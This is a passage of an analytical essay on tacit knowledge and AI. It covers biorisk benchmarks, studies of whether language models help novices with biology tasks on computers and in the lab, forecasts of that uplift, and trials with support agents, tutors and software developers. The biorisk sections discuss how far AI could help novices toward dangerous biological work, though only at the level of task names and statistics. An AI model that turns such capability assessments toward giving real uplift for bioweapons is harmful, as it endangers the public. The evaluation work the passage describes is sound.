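OpenAI's October card, the *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), has a heading for "Biorisk knowledge" but none for tacit knowledge. Infobae describes a test of biological-risk knowledge, made with Gryphon, on which Astra scored 63.3 per cent. This is apparently the same set of questions under a more modest name.

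Older results show that these tests have little room left to measure improvement. In 2024 OpenAI reported that GPT-4o scored 69 per cent on its tacit-knowledge and troubleshooting questions, higher than Astra's raw score two years later. For the o1 models that followed, OpenAI added 50 open-ended questions drawn from problems that experts had solved in their careers, and all the o1 models beat GPT-4o by at least 11 per cent. On the virology test, o3, a leading model of 2025, scored 43.8 per cent and outperformed 94 per cent of the virologists on their own specialities. GPT-5.5 scored 52 per cent when SecureBio tested it in April 2026, and outperformed all the virologists. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives about 54 per cent for the next model.

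Readers should check which version of a test a score refers to. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes a virology test with 279 questions rather than 322 and gives results only for the questions without images. A model that can't interpret a photograph of cells could still do well on those questions.

### Novices with models, and models without novices

These scores are for models answering alone. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) used the same kinds of question in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* to test whether a model helps people with little biology experience. The tasks were "in silico", meaning done on a computer, so nobody in the study handled a living cell.

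The study had two groups of participants. Ten people with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with the internet only and tasks with language models as well. Another 47 people, who had science or engineering backgrounds and could program, did longer tasks, usually one each, with or without models. The tasks came from eight benchmarks, including the virology test and LAB-Bench, and participants had up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI access could use several models from 2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, all since superseded.

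Zhang and colleagues found that novices' accuracy rose from about 5 per cent without models to just over 17 per cent with them, a risk ratio of about 3.5. That is a large effect, although novices with models still got more than four answers in five wrong. The paper reports that they were 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but in the results section they identify this range as one for an odds ratio. An odds ratio compares the odds of a right answer in two groups, and the odds are the chance of getting it right divided by the chance of getting it wrong.

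On the virology test, novices scored 5.1 per cent with the internet and 27.7 per cent with models, while experts scored 22.2 per cent. Novices with models beat experts on three of the four benchmarks for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. The exception was a test of everyday molecular biology methods, on which novices with models scored 25.3 per cent and experts scored 32.5 per cent. These comparisons are not entirely fair to the experts, who had at most 30 minutes per question and could not use a language model.

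On most of the benchmarks with suitable data, however, the best model alone did better than novices who had models. Models scored 49.2 per cent on the molecular biology test, almost twice the score of novices using them, and 60.5 per cent on LAB-Bench, compared with 42.2 per cent for the novices. Most novices tried to verify the models' answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when they compared answers from different models. Those who deferred more to the models tended to do better. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people were not getting the best performance from the models.

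Novices did clearly beat the models on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of hard academic questions, scoring 27.8 per cent against the best model's 21.1. Zhang and colleagues suggest that going back and forth with a model is especially useful for open-ended problems. But the researchers stopped collecting data on this exam early because some participants had found questions from it posted in full online, so the result is weak evidence about working with AI.

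If a novice does best by copying the model's answer, the study measures the model's knowledge more than any skill the novice gained. The study also didn't test what participants could do afterwards without a model. Copying works only because the written answer is the finished product, whereas a novice baker who copies out a model's advice word for word still has to bake the loaf.

Novices with models did no better on a long virology design task than novices with only the internet, scoring 53.4 per cent against 58.2. Everyone in this part of the study had received the published paper on which the task was based, and Zhang and colleagues think this removed most of what a model could have added. The result is uncertain because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and the models sometimes refused to help. Even so, it fits the view that models mainly saved novices the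 trouble of finding the right document.

### Which kind of tacit knowledge the questions reach

These tests mostly measure what Collins calls relational knowledge, because virologists could state the answers when SecureBio asked, and other virologists could check them. SecureBio thinks models assemble this knowledge from fragments in papers, online forums and patents, where it was already written down but too scattered for any one person to collect.

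| Test | What a good score requires | Kind of knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Wagner and Sternberg's tests for managers | Agreeing with successful people about a described situation | Relational, with some of the occupation's current collective standard |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Finding every true statement, often with the help of an image | Relational, with some trained visual recognition |
| ProtocolQA | Fixing an error in a well-known published procedure | Mostly explicit |
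| OpenAI's tacit-knowledge set | Knowing what an author or practitioner could tell you | Relational |
| TroubleshootingBench | Fixing a mistake in an unpublished procedure | Relational |

The questions with images rely least on knowledge that can be put into words. A model may recognise unhealthy cells in a photograph even if nobody could describe all the signs, much as the bakery's program sorted pictures of dough. People learn to recognise these signs through experience, so part of this ability is somatic in Collins's sense. But the questions don't test whether a model could choose what to photograph or take the picture, because somebody has already done both.

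Ryle describes a chess player who has memorised every maxim but cannot see which one fits the position. A model that does well on the virology test can do more than this player, because it matches general knowledge to a particular case. However, an expert has already described that case and decided which details to mention. A novice with a failed experiment would have to do this himself.

SecureBio considers the related objection that asking such detailed questions already takes expertise. It partly accepts this but replies that manuals, tutorials and AI models can bring a person to the point where they get stuck and need an expert. This is plausible for somebody who knows they are stuck, but less so for the colleagues in Collins's laser study, who could ask only about what they knew to ask.

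The tests measure little of the rest of somatic knowledge, because test-takers don't have to pour, cut or hold anything. They measure collective knowledge only as it stood when the answer key was written. If virologists later changed their minds about the best remedy for a common problem, the key would be out of date, and a model that gave the new remedy would lose points.

### High scores as early warnings

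Developers treat a good score as a reason for caution, not as proof that a model can turn a novice into a laboratory scientist. In the Astra card, OpenAI hypothesizes that novices who want to make a known biological weapon are held back mainly by a lack of laboratory skills, "especially tacit knowledge and troubleshooting". If a model does as well as experts on questions about these skills, OpenAI can't rule out that it would give such novices meaningful help. It therefore treats the model as "High" risk and applies stronger safeguards, while accepting that laboratory studies may change this conclusion. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 followed similar reasoning. After a range of tests that included virology questions and LAB-Bench, Anthropic could not rule out significant help from Opus 4 and released it with stricter safeguards.

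The main argument for relying on written tests is that they are quick. SecureBio had access to the unreleased GPT-5.5 for one week, which was enough time to run its benchmarks but would not be enough to teach anyone laboratory work. Different developers can also use the same questions. TakeoverBench's *Biological weapons development* uses the virology test in its tracker because the major companies use it too. Developers may also reasonably think that adding unnecessary safeguards for a few months is a smaller mistake than releasing a dangerous model without them.

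Critics reply that the tests no longer give much warning. According to an analysis by Anson Ho and Arden Berg of the research institute Epoch AI, reported in Intelligibberish's *AI Labs Grade Their Own Biorisk Homework* (2026), models score near the maximum on two of the three main benchmarks for biological risk, developers keep most details of their evaluations private, and none of the tests measures whether a model could help someone succeed in a laboratory. OpenAI partly agrees with the first point, since it is considering retiring both the tacit-knowledge set and TroubleshootingBench. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's objection to written instructions would apply even if a model's answers were perfect.

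Both sides can be right, because high and low scores are not equally informative. A model that fails these questions can't supply the answers to a novice, so low scores were some reassurance when models still got them. They didn't rule out danger, since a model might help someone in ways the questions don't cover, such as by persuading them to keep going after ten failures. A high score means that the model can supply the answers, but not that a novice can use them, and trials at the laboratory bench have found much smaller gains than the scores would suggest. Once every leading model beats every expert, each new release gets the same result, so a developer can't use the test to judge whether the danger has grown.

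The scores are easy to overinterpret. Zhang and colleagues write that models may be "materially lowering" the barrier of expertise and tacit technical knowledge, although they also call it an urgent open question how their results carry over to physical laboratories. The Beam report is more careful, saying that the virology test measures knowledge rather than the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish.

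Developers have begun to try tests closer to laboratory work. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one in which the model had to carry out a simulated laboratory workflow by itself, using harmless organisms. This tests whether a model can plan and adjust a whole series of steps, which no single question does. But a simulated experiment can go wrong only in ways its programmers allowed for, so they too have to make their knowledge of failures explicit before they can test a model on it.

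## Laboratory trials with novices

Until 2026, the published studies of novices doing laboratory work with AI were small, short or both. The largest so far is a trial with 153 people that Active Site, a non-profit research organisation, ran in the summer of 2025. Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues described it in February 2026 in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

### Eight weeks at the bench

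The researchers recruited people from the Boston area who had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects, so some already knew some biology despite being new to laboratory work.

An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 novices to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and LLMs. The LLM group could choose any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. They started with models such as o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, and gained access to GPT-5 for the last two weeks. The internet group could search, watch videos and read forums, but the researchers blocked LLMs on their devices. Nobody in either group could post questions or send messages, so they had no human adviser.

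There were 39 sessions of four hours, and participants worked alone on five tasks:

- micropipetting, which means measuring out tiny volumes of liquid accurately
- cell culture, which means keeping human cells alive and growing over several generations
- molecular cloning, which means joining pieces of DNA into a specified design
- virus production, using a harmless virus that cannot copy itself
- RNA quantification, which means measuring how much RNA a sample contains.

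Cell culture, cloning and virus production made up the "core sequence", which represents the main stages of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers told participants what each task should achieve but not how to do it, and participants had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. But they had a fully equipped laboratory and could try each task as often as they liked, the cloning was simpler than usual, and they didn't have to join the tasks into one continuous project. Completing the core sequence was therefore much easier than building a virus from scratch.

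Participants knew which group they were in, but the scientists who judged their samples did not. Two coordinators, who took no part in the judging, collected the samples and mixed the groups' samples together. The researchers registered their main outcome in advance. After the trial, they lowered the pass mark for virus production because they had supplied too little material for the original one, but did so before learning who had been in which group.

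### Four successes against five

In the LLM group, 4 of 77 people completed the core sequence, compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group. The risk ratio is

(4 / 77) ÷ (5 / 76) ≈ 0.052 ÷ 0.066 ≈ 0.79

At face value, the result suggests that LLMs reduced a novice's chance of finishing by about a fifth. But if two more people with LLMs had succeeded, their group's success rate would have been 1.18 times that of novices without LLMs. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the observed ratio, roughly the range of true ratios that fit the data reasonably well, runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so LLMs may have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubled it.

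The interval is so wide because hardly anyone finished. Hong and colleagues sized the trial on the assumption that 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the LLM group would complete the core sequence. About 75 people in each group would then have given them a 90 per cent chance of detecting the difference. But only 6.6 per cent of the internet group completed it, which left about a 36 per cent chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2, equivalent to a rise from 6.6 per cent to about 12 per cent. The trial would therefore probably have missed a near-doubling of the success rate.

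To get more from the data, the researchers fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together, an analysis they had not planned beforehand. The model assumes that the effects of LLMs on different tasks are related but not identical. If a baking assistant helped beginners about equally with rolls, flatbread and rye bread, but hardly anyone managed croissants with or without it, it would be reasonable to let the first three results influence the estimate of its effect on croissants, but not to assume that the effect is the same.

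This model estimates a risk ratio of 1.32 for the core sequence, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.69 to 2.35. For a typical task of the same kind outside the trial, it estimates 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A credible interval contains the true value with 95 per cent probability if the model's assumptions are right. On those assumptions, LLMs probably help a little and are unlikely to multiply the success rate by more than about 2.6.

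The figure of 1.42 is an estimated ratio of success rates on a hypothetical task. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on the trial, incorrectly presents it as an improvement in people's progress from step to step.

The model gives 1.32 for the main outcome, completing the whole core sequence, although the LLM group did slightly worse on it, with 4 completions against 5 in the internet group. In the LLM group, 14 people completed virus production and 12 completed cloning, compared with 9 and 14 in the internet group. The main outcome depended on whether the same few people happened to succeed at both tasks, whereas the model also uses the results of everyone who succeeded at only one. Its average would be misleading, however, if LLMs really help with cell culture and hinder cloning.

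The researchers also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps and found that the LLM group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. (Active Site's own summary gives 16 out of 17.) Such counts are weaker evidence than they seem because the steps within a task are not independent. Someone who reaches the fifth step has also completed the first four, so a small early lead can carry over into later steps. A further analysis that accounted for the order of the steps estimated an 81 to 96 per cent probability, depending on the task, that LLMs helped people get further.

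### What was missing from each task

| Task | Internet only | Internet and LLMs | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 78% | 82% | 1.05 | 0.89 to 1.25 |
| Cell culture | 55% | 69% | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 |
| RNA quantification | 7% | 10% | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 |
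| Core sequence | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |

The cell culture result is the most interesting one for the view that tacit knowledge protects technical work from novices. People usually learn cell culture from a mentor, who shows them how to keep everything sterile and what healthy cells look like. Yet 55.3 per cent of the people who had only the internet learned to do it well enough to pass, without meeting anyone who already could. Hong and colleagues say that this was much higher than anticipated, although their sample-size calculation had assumed 53 per cent.

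People must therefore be able to learn some of what a mentor passes on in cell culture from other sources or by practising, and both are likely. Biologists have been growing cells for decades and have published many instructions and videos, whereas the physicists Collins studied were building a laser that only a few people had ever made. Participants could also see when their cells died and start again. Those who succeeded with the internet alone typically needed four attempts.

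With LLMs, 68.8 per cent succeeded, about six days sooner on average. The difference in success rates fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, the difference was larger (79.7 per cent against 62.5) and statistically significant (P = 0.025). The researchers tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of tests, so one result this strong could be due to chance. If the effect is real, some of the missing knowledge was probably relational. The transcripts show that people got step-by-step instructions for cell culture from the models, and written steps would not have helped much if people had lacked only manual skill.

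Micropipetting is a manual skill too, and most people in both groups learned it. Among those who passed, participants with LLMs typically needed five attempts, and those without LLMs needed eight. Each attempt produced a measured score, so participants could correct their technique without anyone describing the right movement.

In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, written for SecureBio, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that people who work on biosecurity rely too heavily on novices' lack of laboratory experience. They say that the simplest kind of misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. The results for micropipetting and cell culture support their view that novices can easily acquire such skills one at a time. The results for the core sequence are more reassuring, because about 19 in 20 participants failed to complete all three tasks within eight weeks, even with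 the materials provided.

Cloning, the only task on which the LLM group had a lower success rate, went wrong for a different reason. Much of the difficulty was in working out from written DNA sequences which pieces and reagents to request. The models often gave incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong reagents, so although the LLM group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, it requested the correct ones at about the same rate.

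This was an error in explicit knowledge, because a competent biologist could have found the right answer without entering a laboratory and written it down for someone else. The researchers' expectations were also least accurate for the cloning task. They had assumed that 58.5 per cent of the internet group and 85.5 per cent of the LLM group would complete it, so they expected it to be easier than cell culture.

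Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, describe a later analysis of the transcripts, in which SecureBio and RAND found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice and concluded that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. This undermines a common reading of the trial, that the models supplied all the knowledge and the novices failed only because they lacked manual skill. *From Protocol to Pipette*, for example, contrasts the trial with Zhang and colleagues' work on written tasks and concludes that the cognitive barriers to dangerous biology are falling faster than the physical ones. The cognitive barrier had not fallen in the cloning task, though the broader conclusion may still be true.

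The results for the remaining two tasks are harder to interpret. Participants could attempt virus production only after succeeding at cell culture, so the low success rate for virus production partly reflects how many people got to try it. RNA quantification became available only in the 23rd session, which left less than half the trial to learn it. The LLM group did better on both tasks, but so few people succeeded that chance could easily explain the difference.

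### The pilot at Los Alamos

The smaller study by Romero-Severson and colleagues, described earlier, looks more favourable to AI, since the five people with o1 did somewhat better than the five with only the internet. Both groups had to make harmless bacteria produce a particular protein, in three one-day stages. Most of the failures on the first attempt came on the second day.

The usually quoted counts, four people with o1 and three without after two attempts, are of participants who completed all three days. The study's stated criterion for success was that the samples contained the protein. A laboratory instrument confirmed this for three of the four finishers with o1 and two of the three without.

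With five people in each group, the o1 group would need at least four more successes than the other before chance became an unlikely explanation. If o1 made no difference, and the four people who finished on the first attempt would have finished in either group, random assignment would still put at least three of them in the o1 group about 26 per cent of the time. Half the time, chance alone would also give the o1 group at least as large a share of the confirmed results as it had.

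The pilot's design may also have hidden some of the effect, because an expert was available to mentor people in both groups when they got stuck. The task may also have been too easy, since most of the internet group eventually completed it. Romero-Severson and colleagues therefore recommend tasks that almost nobody can do without AI. The core sequence in the larger trial met that standard, but it produced only nine successes to analyse. A task that about half the internet group can complete gives a better chance of detecting a moderate effect in either direction.

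Romero-Severson and colleagues, whose own study was small, think people vary too much in aptitude and motivation for such studies to rely on significance tests. They would rather record in detail how people use the AI system and where they go wrong. Their observations support this approach. In an early version of the study, volunteers used a model that could talk to them and watch through a camera. It confidently told them to press a red button on equipment that had none. Volunteers also found its interruptions distracting and mostly went back to reading text. Those who later used o1 had fewer such problems but complained that its long answers slowed them down.

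These observations cannot establish how common the problems are, but they reveal a kind of missing knowledge that cannot be seen in the success rates. The model had no information about which machine was on the bench. Anyone in the room could have supplied it, so the gap was relational in Collins's terms, even though it looked like clumsiness with equipment.

### What forecasters expected

Before the results of the larger trial were known, its organisers asked the Forecasting Research Institute to collect predictions. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the predictions of 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The table shows the median predictions for the core sequence, and its last two columns are calculated from those medians.

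| | Internet only | Internet and LLMs | Difference in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 10 | 1.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 8 | 2.0 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 15 | 2.3 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 | 0.8 |

The forecasters clearly overestimated the difference in percentage points. The trial's 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −9.9 to 6.9 points, which excludes even the superforecasters' prediction of 8. But all three predicted ratios fall inside the interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the forecasters were not clearly wrong about the ratio. The results are compatible with LLMs doubling a novice's chances, provided those chances were very small to begin with.

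The virologists predicted much better results for novices than any other group did, both with and without AI. If specialists exaggerated the mystery of their craft, we would expect them to predict worse results. The virologists may have stopped noticing how much they know, like the Soviet weapons scientist in Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's interview. However, there were only 17 virologists, and Parry and colleagues warn that differences between such small groups are noisy.

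The results changed forecasters' views of the danger only a little. Parry and colleagues had asked them how likely people were to cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. Of the 65 who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent.

### Why the models helped so little

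If the true effect was small, there are several possible reasons, and they lead to different expectations about newer models.

Novices may be unable to recognise bad advice. In Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, said that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". A trained biologist might have caught such errors in the cloning task, but a novice could discover them only by failing. Participants with LLMs seem to have noticed something was wrong. Between the second week and the eighth, they became less convinced that the models were helping, while participants without LLMs became more convinced that the models would have helped.

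This explanation fits Polanyi's view that people need some skill to use advice, but the trial is a poor test of it because the researchers recruited only novices, and even the most experienced of them had very little experience. Participants with more biology experience did not gain noticeably more from LLMs in the cell culture task, and the estimate suggests they gained slightly less.

Another possibility is that the models could have given more help than the participants got from them. One of the trial's authors makes this point in a post published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A trial measures a model's ability and its users' skill together, and many people may be slow to learn how to use a model well. In this trial, 40 per cent of the LLM group never uploaded a picture, although a model might have been able to tell from a photograph why an experiment was failing.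 On written tasks, too, novices with models usually did worse than the best model alone.

The usage data from within the trial don't clearly show whether LLMs helped with cell culture. Hong and colleagues note that neither heavier LLM use nor uploading more pictures predicted success. But the odds ratio for heavier use is 1.39, with an interval from 0.71 to 2.73, which is compatible with a substantial benefit or none. Participants also chose how much to use the models, and those whose cells kept dying had more reason to ask for help, which could hide a benefit.

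Text may be the wrong medium for some of this work. Participants in both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single LLM, and Hong and colleagues cite this to support their suggestion that demonstration may work better than text. The internet group's preference is weak evidence for this, because they had no LLM to compare with YouTube. The LLM group could split their choices among several models, which may have helped YouTube rank first. Their preference is still worth taking seriously, since they had both kinds of help for eight weeks and kept returning to the videos.

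But both groups had YouTube, so the trial measured how much text from an LLM adds when novices can already watch experts work, not how much they can learn from text alone. The text may add little because the videos are good. The difference between text and video also doesn't explain why the largest gain in percentage points came in cell culture, the task that was supposed to depend most on demonstration, or why the models did worst on cloning, where the hardest part was written down.

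Finally, the participants may have run out of time. People with LLMs got further through most tasks but did not finish the core sequence more often, as we would expect if they were ahead when the trial stopped. More time would probably have raised success in both groups, but it is hard to predict which would have gained more. In cell culture, half the LLM group had succeeded by about day 31 and half the internet group by about day 45, so a trial that ended after five weeks would have found a larger difference in that task than one that gave the internet group time to catch up.

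These explanations can all be partly true, and two groups are not enough to separate them. A third group with written instructions checked by experts would help. If its members did much better than the LLM group, the cause would be the models' errors or how participants questioned them. If they did no better, the cause would more likely be the medium, the time or a lack of practice. A fourth group, using the same models after several weeks of training, could help separate bad advice from bad questions. METR says most of the trial's $1.9 million cost was fixed and adding another model would be straightforward, though setting up the trial took four people more than a year.

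### The missing trial of 2026 models

As of early November 2026, no published laboratory trial appears to have tested novices using 2026 models. Four new frontier models came out during the first trial. METR proposes repeating such trials about twice a year so that developers can check their written tests, which are faster to run, against the results.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that models' advice became more accurate between mid-2025 and 2026. In a cloning problem they use as an example, an older model recommends the wrong pieces of DNA and the wrong method, while a newer one gets both right. More accurate advice removes one obstacle for novices, but no one has yet observed novices trying to follow it.

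The first trial allows a rough estimate of how much correct advice on cloning could achieve by itself. If all 77 people in the LLM group had completed the cloning task and nothing else had changed, at most the 14 who completed virus production could have finished the core sequence, which is 18 per cent instead of 5. The limit could be higher, because time saved on cloning might have let more people complete virus production. Forecasters expect a much smaller rise. After seeing the 2025 results, they predicted a median success rate of 7 per cent for people with LLMs if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11 per cent in 2030.

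## Trials in software and service work

The laboratory trials tested manual skill, factual knowledge and judgement together, so novices could have failed for lack of any of them. Programmers and text-chat support agents do nearly everything at a keyboard, so somatic knowledge can explain very little of what they gain from AI. Any knowledge they lack is more likely to be relational or collective, in Collins's sense, or a fact they haven't found.

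### Five thousand support agents

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 agents who gave technical support by text chat for a large American software company. Most agents worked in the Philippines, and their customers were small businesses in the United States. Chats averaged about 40 minutes, and agents spent much of that time working out what was wrong.

An outside company built an AI assistant for the software company's agents from a GPT model older than ChatGPT. It trained the model further on the software company's past chats, using labels that recorded how long each chat took, whether the agent solved the problem, and whether the software company considered that agent a top performer. The assistant suggested replies during a chat and linked to technical documents. Agents could send a suggestion, edit it or ignore it.

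Agents got access at different times, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021, because only two people could train them and the budget was limited. The researchers could therefore compare each agent's change after getting the assistant with the change over the same months among agents who didn't yet have it. For example, if one agent goes from 2.0 solved problems an hour to 2.4, while a colleague without the assistant goes from 2.0 to 2.1, the estimated effect is 0.3 problems an hour.

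The average effect was 0.3 more problems solved an hour, a gain of 15 per cent on the agents' earlier rate of 1.97. Customer satisfaction and the share of problems solved hardly changed, so the agents worked faster without a noticeable drop in quality.

Weaker and newer agents gained the most. The fifth of agents with the worst previous performance solved 36 per cent more problems an hour, while the best fifth solved no more than before. Agents who had the assistant from the start were solving 2.5 problems an hour after two months, whereas those who never had it took eight to ten months to reach that rate. Among the best agents, the share of problems solved and customer satisfaction both fell slightly.

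Managers chose which agents to train first, and they might have chosen people who were about to improve anyway. A pilot in August 2020 partly addresses this problem, because the company randomly chose about half of some 50 agents to use the assistant. The researchers could not identify the control group, so they compared the 22 agents who had the assistant with other colleagues and found a similar gain. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a later experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, which also assigned a chat assistant at random. Agents with the assistant identified problems sooner, finished chats faster and received better ratings. Managers' choices are therefore unlikely to explain the whole gain in speed, though neither study shows what the assistant passed on to agents.

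### Whether the best agents' habits spread

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the assistant learned unwritten practices from the best agents and spread them to the rest. For instance, top agents often ask more questions before settling on a diagnosis, which takes longer at first but makes them less likely to waste time on the wrong problem. A model trained on labelled chats could learn to do the same without anyone stating a rule.

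The assistant gave agents sentences to use in the chat they were having, rather than rules. This is more like Gascoigne and Thornton's "like this" than a page in a manual. Because the job consists of writing, an agent can send a good suggestion unchanged.

The agents who followed the suggestions most closely in their first month gained nearly 25 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for those who followed them least. That fits the explanation, although agents keen to improve may have been more willing to take advice.

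The researchers also compared the wording of chats on a scale from 0 for unrelated texts to 1 for texts with the same meaning. The similarity between high-skill and low-skill agents rose from 0.55 to 0.61 among agents with the assistant, but did not change among those without it. Low-skill agents changed their wording more than high-skill ones did. But both groups were receiving suggestions from the same system, which could make their wording more alike even if the suggestions originated with neither group. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call the evidence only suggestive, partly because customers' questions may also have changed.

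The best evidence that agents learned something comes from outages of the assistant. On 10 September 2020, for example, an engineer's test crashed it, and almost no chats received suggestions. If agents had only been copying the suggestions, they would have returned to their old speed during outages. Agents who had used the assistant for a month were not much faster during outages than before they got it, but those who had used it for three months were. The improvement appeared among agents who had followed the suggestions closely from the start and not among those who had often ignored them.

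An outage tests whether agents can work without the AI's suggestions, much as losing her phone would test the beginner who photographs her dough. The results are noisy because outages were rare, and the outages may have coincided with easier chats. The data for outages cover only how long each chat took, not whether the agent solved the customer's problem. Agents who chose to follow the suggestions may also have been quicker learners already.

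Even if the agents did learn, they may not have learned the best agents' habits. The assistant linked to pages of explicit knowledge, such as how to set up deductions from an employee's wages for child support. A new agent who remembers such a page during an outage will be faster without having gained any tacit knowledge. The assistant also improved agents' English, especially in the Philippines, which a language model could do without being trained on support chats. Its makers had separately trained it to favour replies that express empathy, so some of its politeness may have come from that training rather than from the best agents.

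The raw figures rose for agents at every skill level after they got the assistant, which is evidence against another possible explanation, regression to the mean. Agents who have just had a bad month usually do better the next month anyway, but regression to the mean would also have lowered the best agents' figures.

The study is therefore good evidence that a model trained on records of work can help beginners do that work, and fair evidence that some of them keep part of the benefit. It is weaker evidence about whose knowledge they acquired. The company could have tested this by training one assistant on its best agents' chats and another on average agents' chats, then giving each to a similar group of beginners.

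Because the company already stored its chats, it avoided much of the usual work of codifying what its agents knew. But the best agents relied more on the suggestions over time, even though these slightly worsened their work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that if top agents stop finding their own solutions, later versions of the assistant will have less to learn from. They also ask whether companies should pay workers for the examples they provide.

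### Rules drawn from expert tutors

Unlike the support study, the tutoring experiment by Cho and colleagues directly compared what a model learned from experts with what experts could say themselves. It tested GPT-4o's steps against the method based on interviews with expert tutors. All the novices, including those who received no advice, first saw the same three examples of expert replies.

Each reply's score, from 0 to 10, was the average of how useful and how caring it was. The table gives the estimated difference between an expert's score and a novice's score for replies to the same mistake. A negative figure means the novices scored higher.

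| Advice that novices received | Gap to experts, in points |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Method from interviews with experts | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o's steps, written without seeing the conversations | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o's steps from the conversations, limited to three | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o's steps from the conversations, with no limit | −0.09 |

Only the last set of steps did better than the experts' own method, by about half a point. The advantage was almost entirely in how caring the replies were. The difference in usefulness was too small to distinguish from chance.

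The two sets of advice treated encouragement differently, which may explain this. GPT-4o's second step was to begin by acknowledging the pupil's effort, and its last was to end with encouragement. About 60 per cent of the replies written with these steps opened with something like "Great job" or "Good try". The method from the interviews included encouragement only as one item in a list of possible strategies. So the experts, or the researchers who interviewed them, had put this part of the experts' knowledge into words but had not turned it into an instruction that a beginner could follow immediately.

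Similar advice was available to anyone online. In another test, Cho and colleagues had GPT-4o write the replies itself, using general tutoring tips from two American colleges. These replies scored about as well overall as those it wrote using the steps from the conversations. They were less useful but at least as caring. Nobody gave the college tips to the novices, so we don't know whether the tips would have closed the gap just as well.

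The method depended on having enough examples and a capable model. When GPT-4o was given only one to three conversations, the quality of the replies was low and unstable. It improved with more conversations and then levelled off. With Claude 3 Haiku, a weaker model from 2024, the experts' own method worked better than anything the model extracted. This supports the claim that the better models learned something from the conversations.

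GPT-4o both wrote the steps and scored the replies, so its scores might have been biased toward replies that followed those steps. Scores from another company's model showed a similar pattern. Experienced human tutors ranked the replies for caring in much the same order as GPT-4o, but agreed with it only moderately on usefulness. The effect on how caring novices sounded is therefore better established than any effect on how well they taught.

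### Asking simulated employees

Both of these systems learned from existing records of experts at work. Where no records exist, someone has to ask the people who know. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts*, Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues (2025) built an LLM agent to ask people what the columns in an undocumented table of company data meant.

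The agent questions one employee, updates its description of the table, scores the description and looks for gaps. It then questions the same person further or moves to someone else, often a colleague the last person mentioned. It recovered a complete description in 94.9 per cent of 864 trial runs, and could do so without speaking to the only specialist.

But the employees were LLMs as well. The researchers gave one simulated employee all the facts, one for each column, and let them spread through an imaginary company by a formula borrowed from the study of epidemics. The rate at which an employee passes on a fact falls with time t:

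β(t) = β₀ × e^(−γt)

β₀ is the initial rate at which an employee passes on a fact, and γ sets how quickly that rate falls. If γ were 0.5 per week, the rate after four weeks would be about 14 per cent of β₀. As a result, some employees ended up with several facts and others with none.

All the missing knowledge was relational by design, since the researchers had to write each fact down before a simulated employee could know it. The agent also started with the names of the columns, so it knew what to ask about, while the physicists who visited the laser laboratories Collins studied often did not. A real employee might also forget, guess, or keep quiet to protect her job. The experiment is evidence that an LLM can find scattered facts by asking around when people can state them, but it does not test whether questions can draw out knowledge that people find hard to put into words.

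### Developers who were slower with AI

In METR's trial with software developers, the people using the AI already had the expert knowledge, which reversed the usual arrangement. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who worked on large open-source projects. On average, they had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had more than a million lines of code.

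The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined whether they could use AI for each task. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which newer models have since replaced. They could also choose not to use AI on those tasks.

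The researchers measured the proportional change in average completion time:

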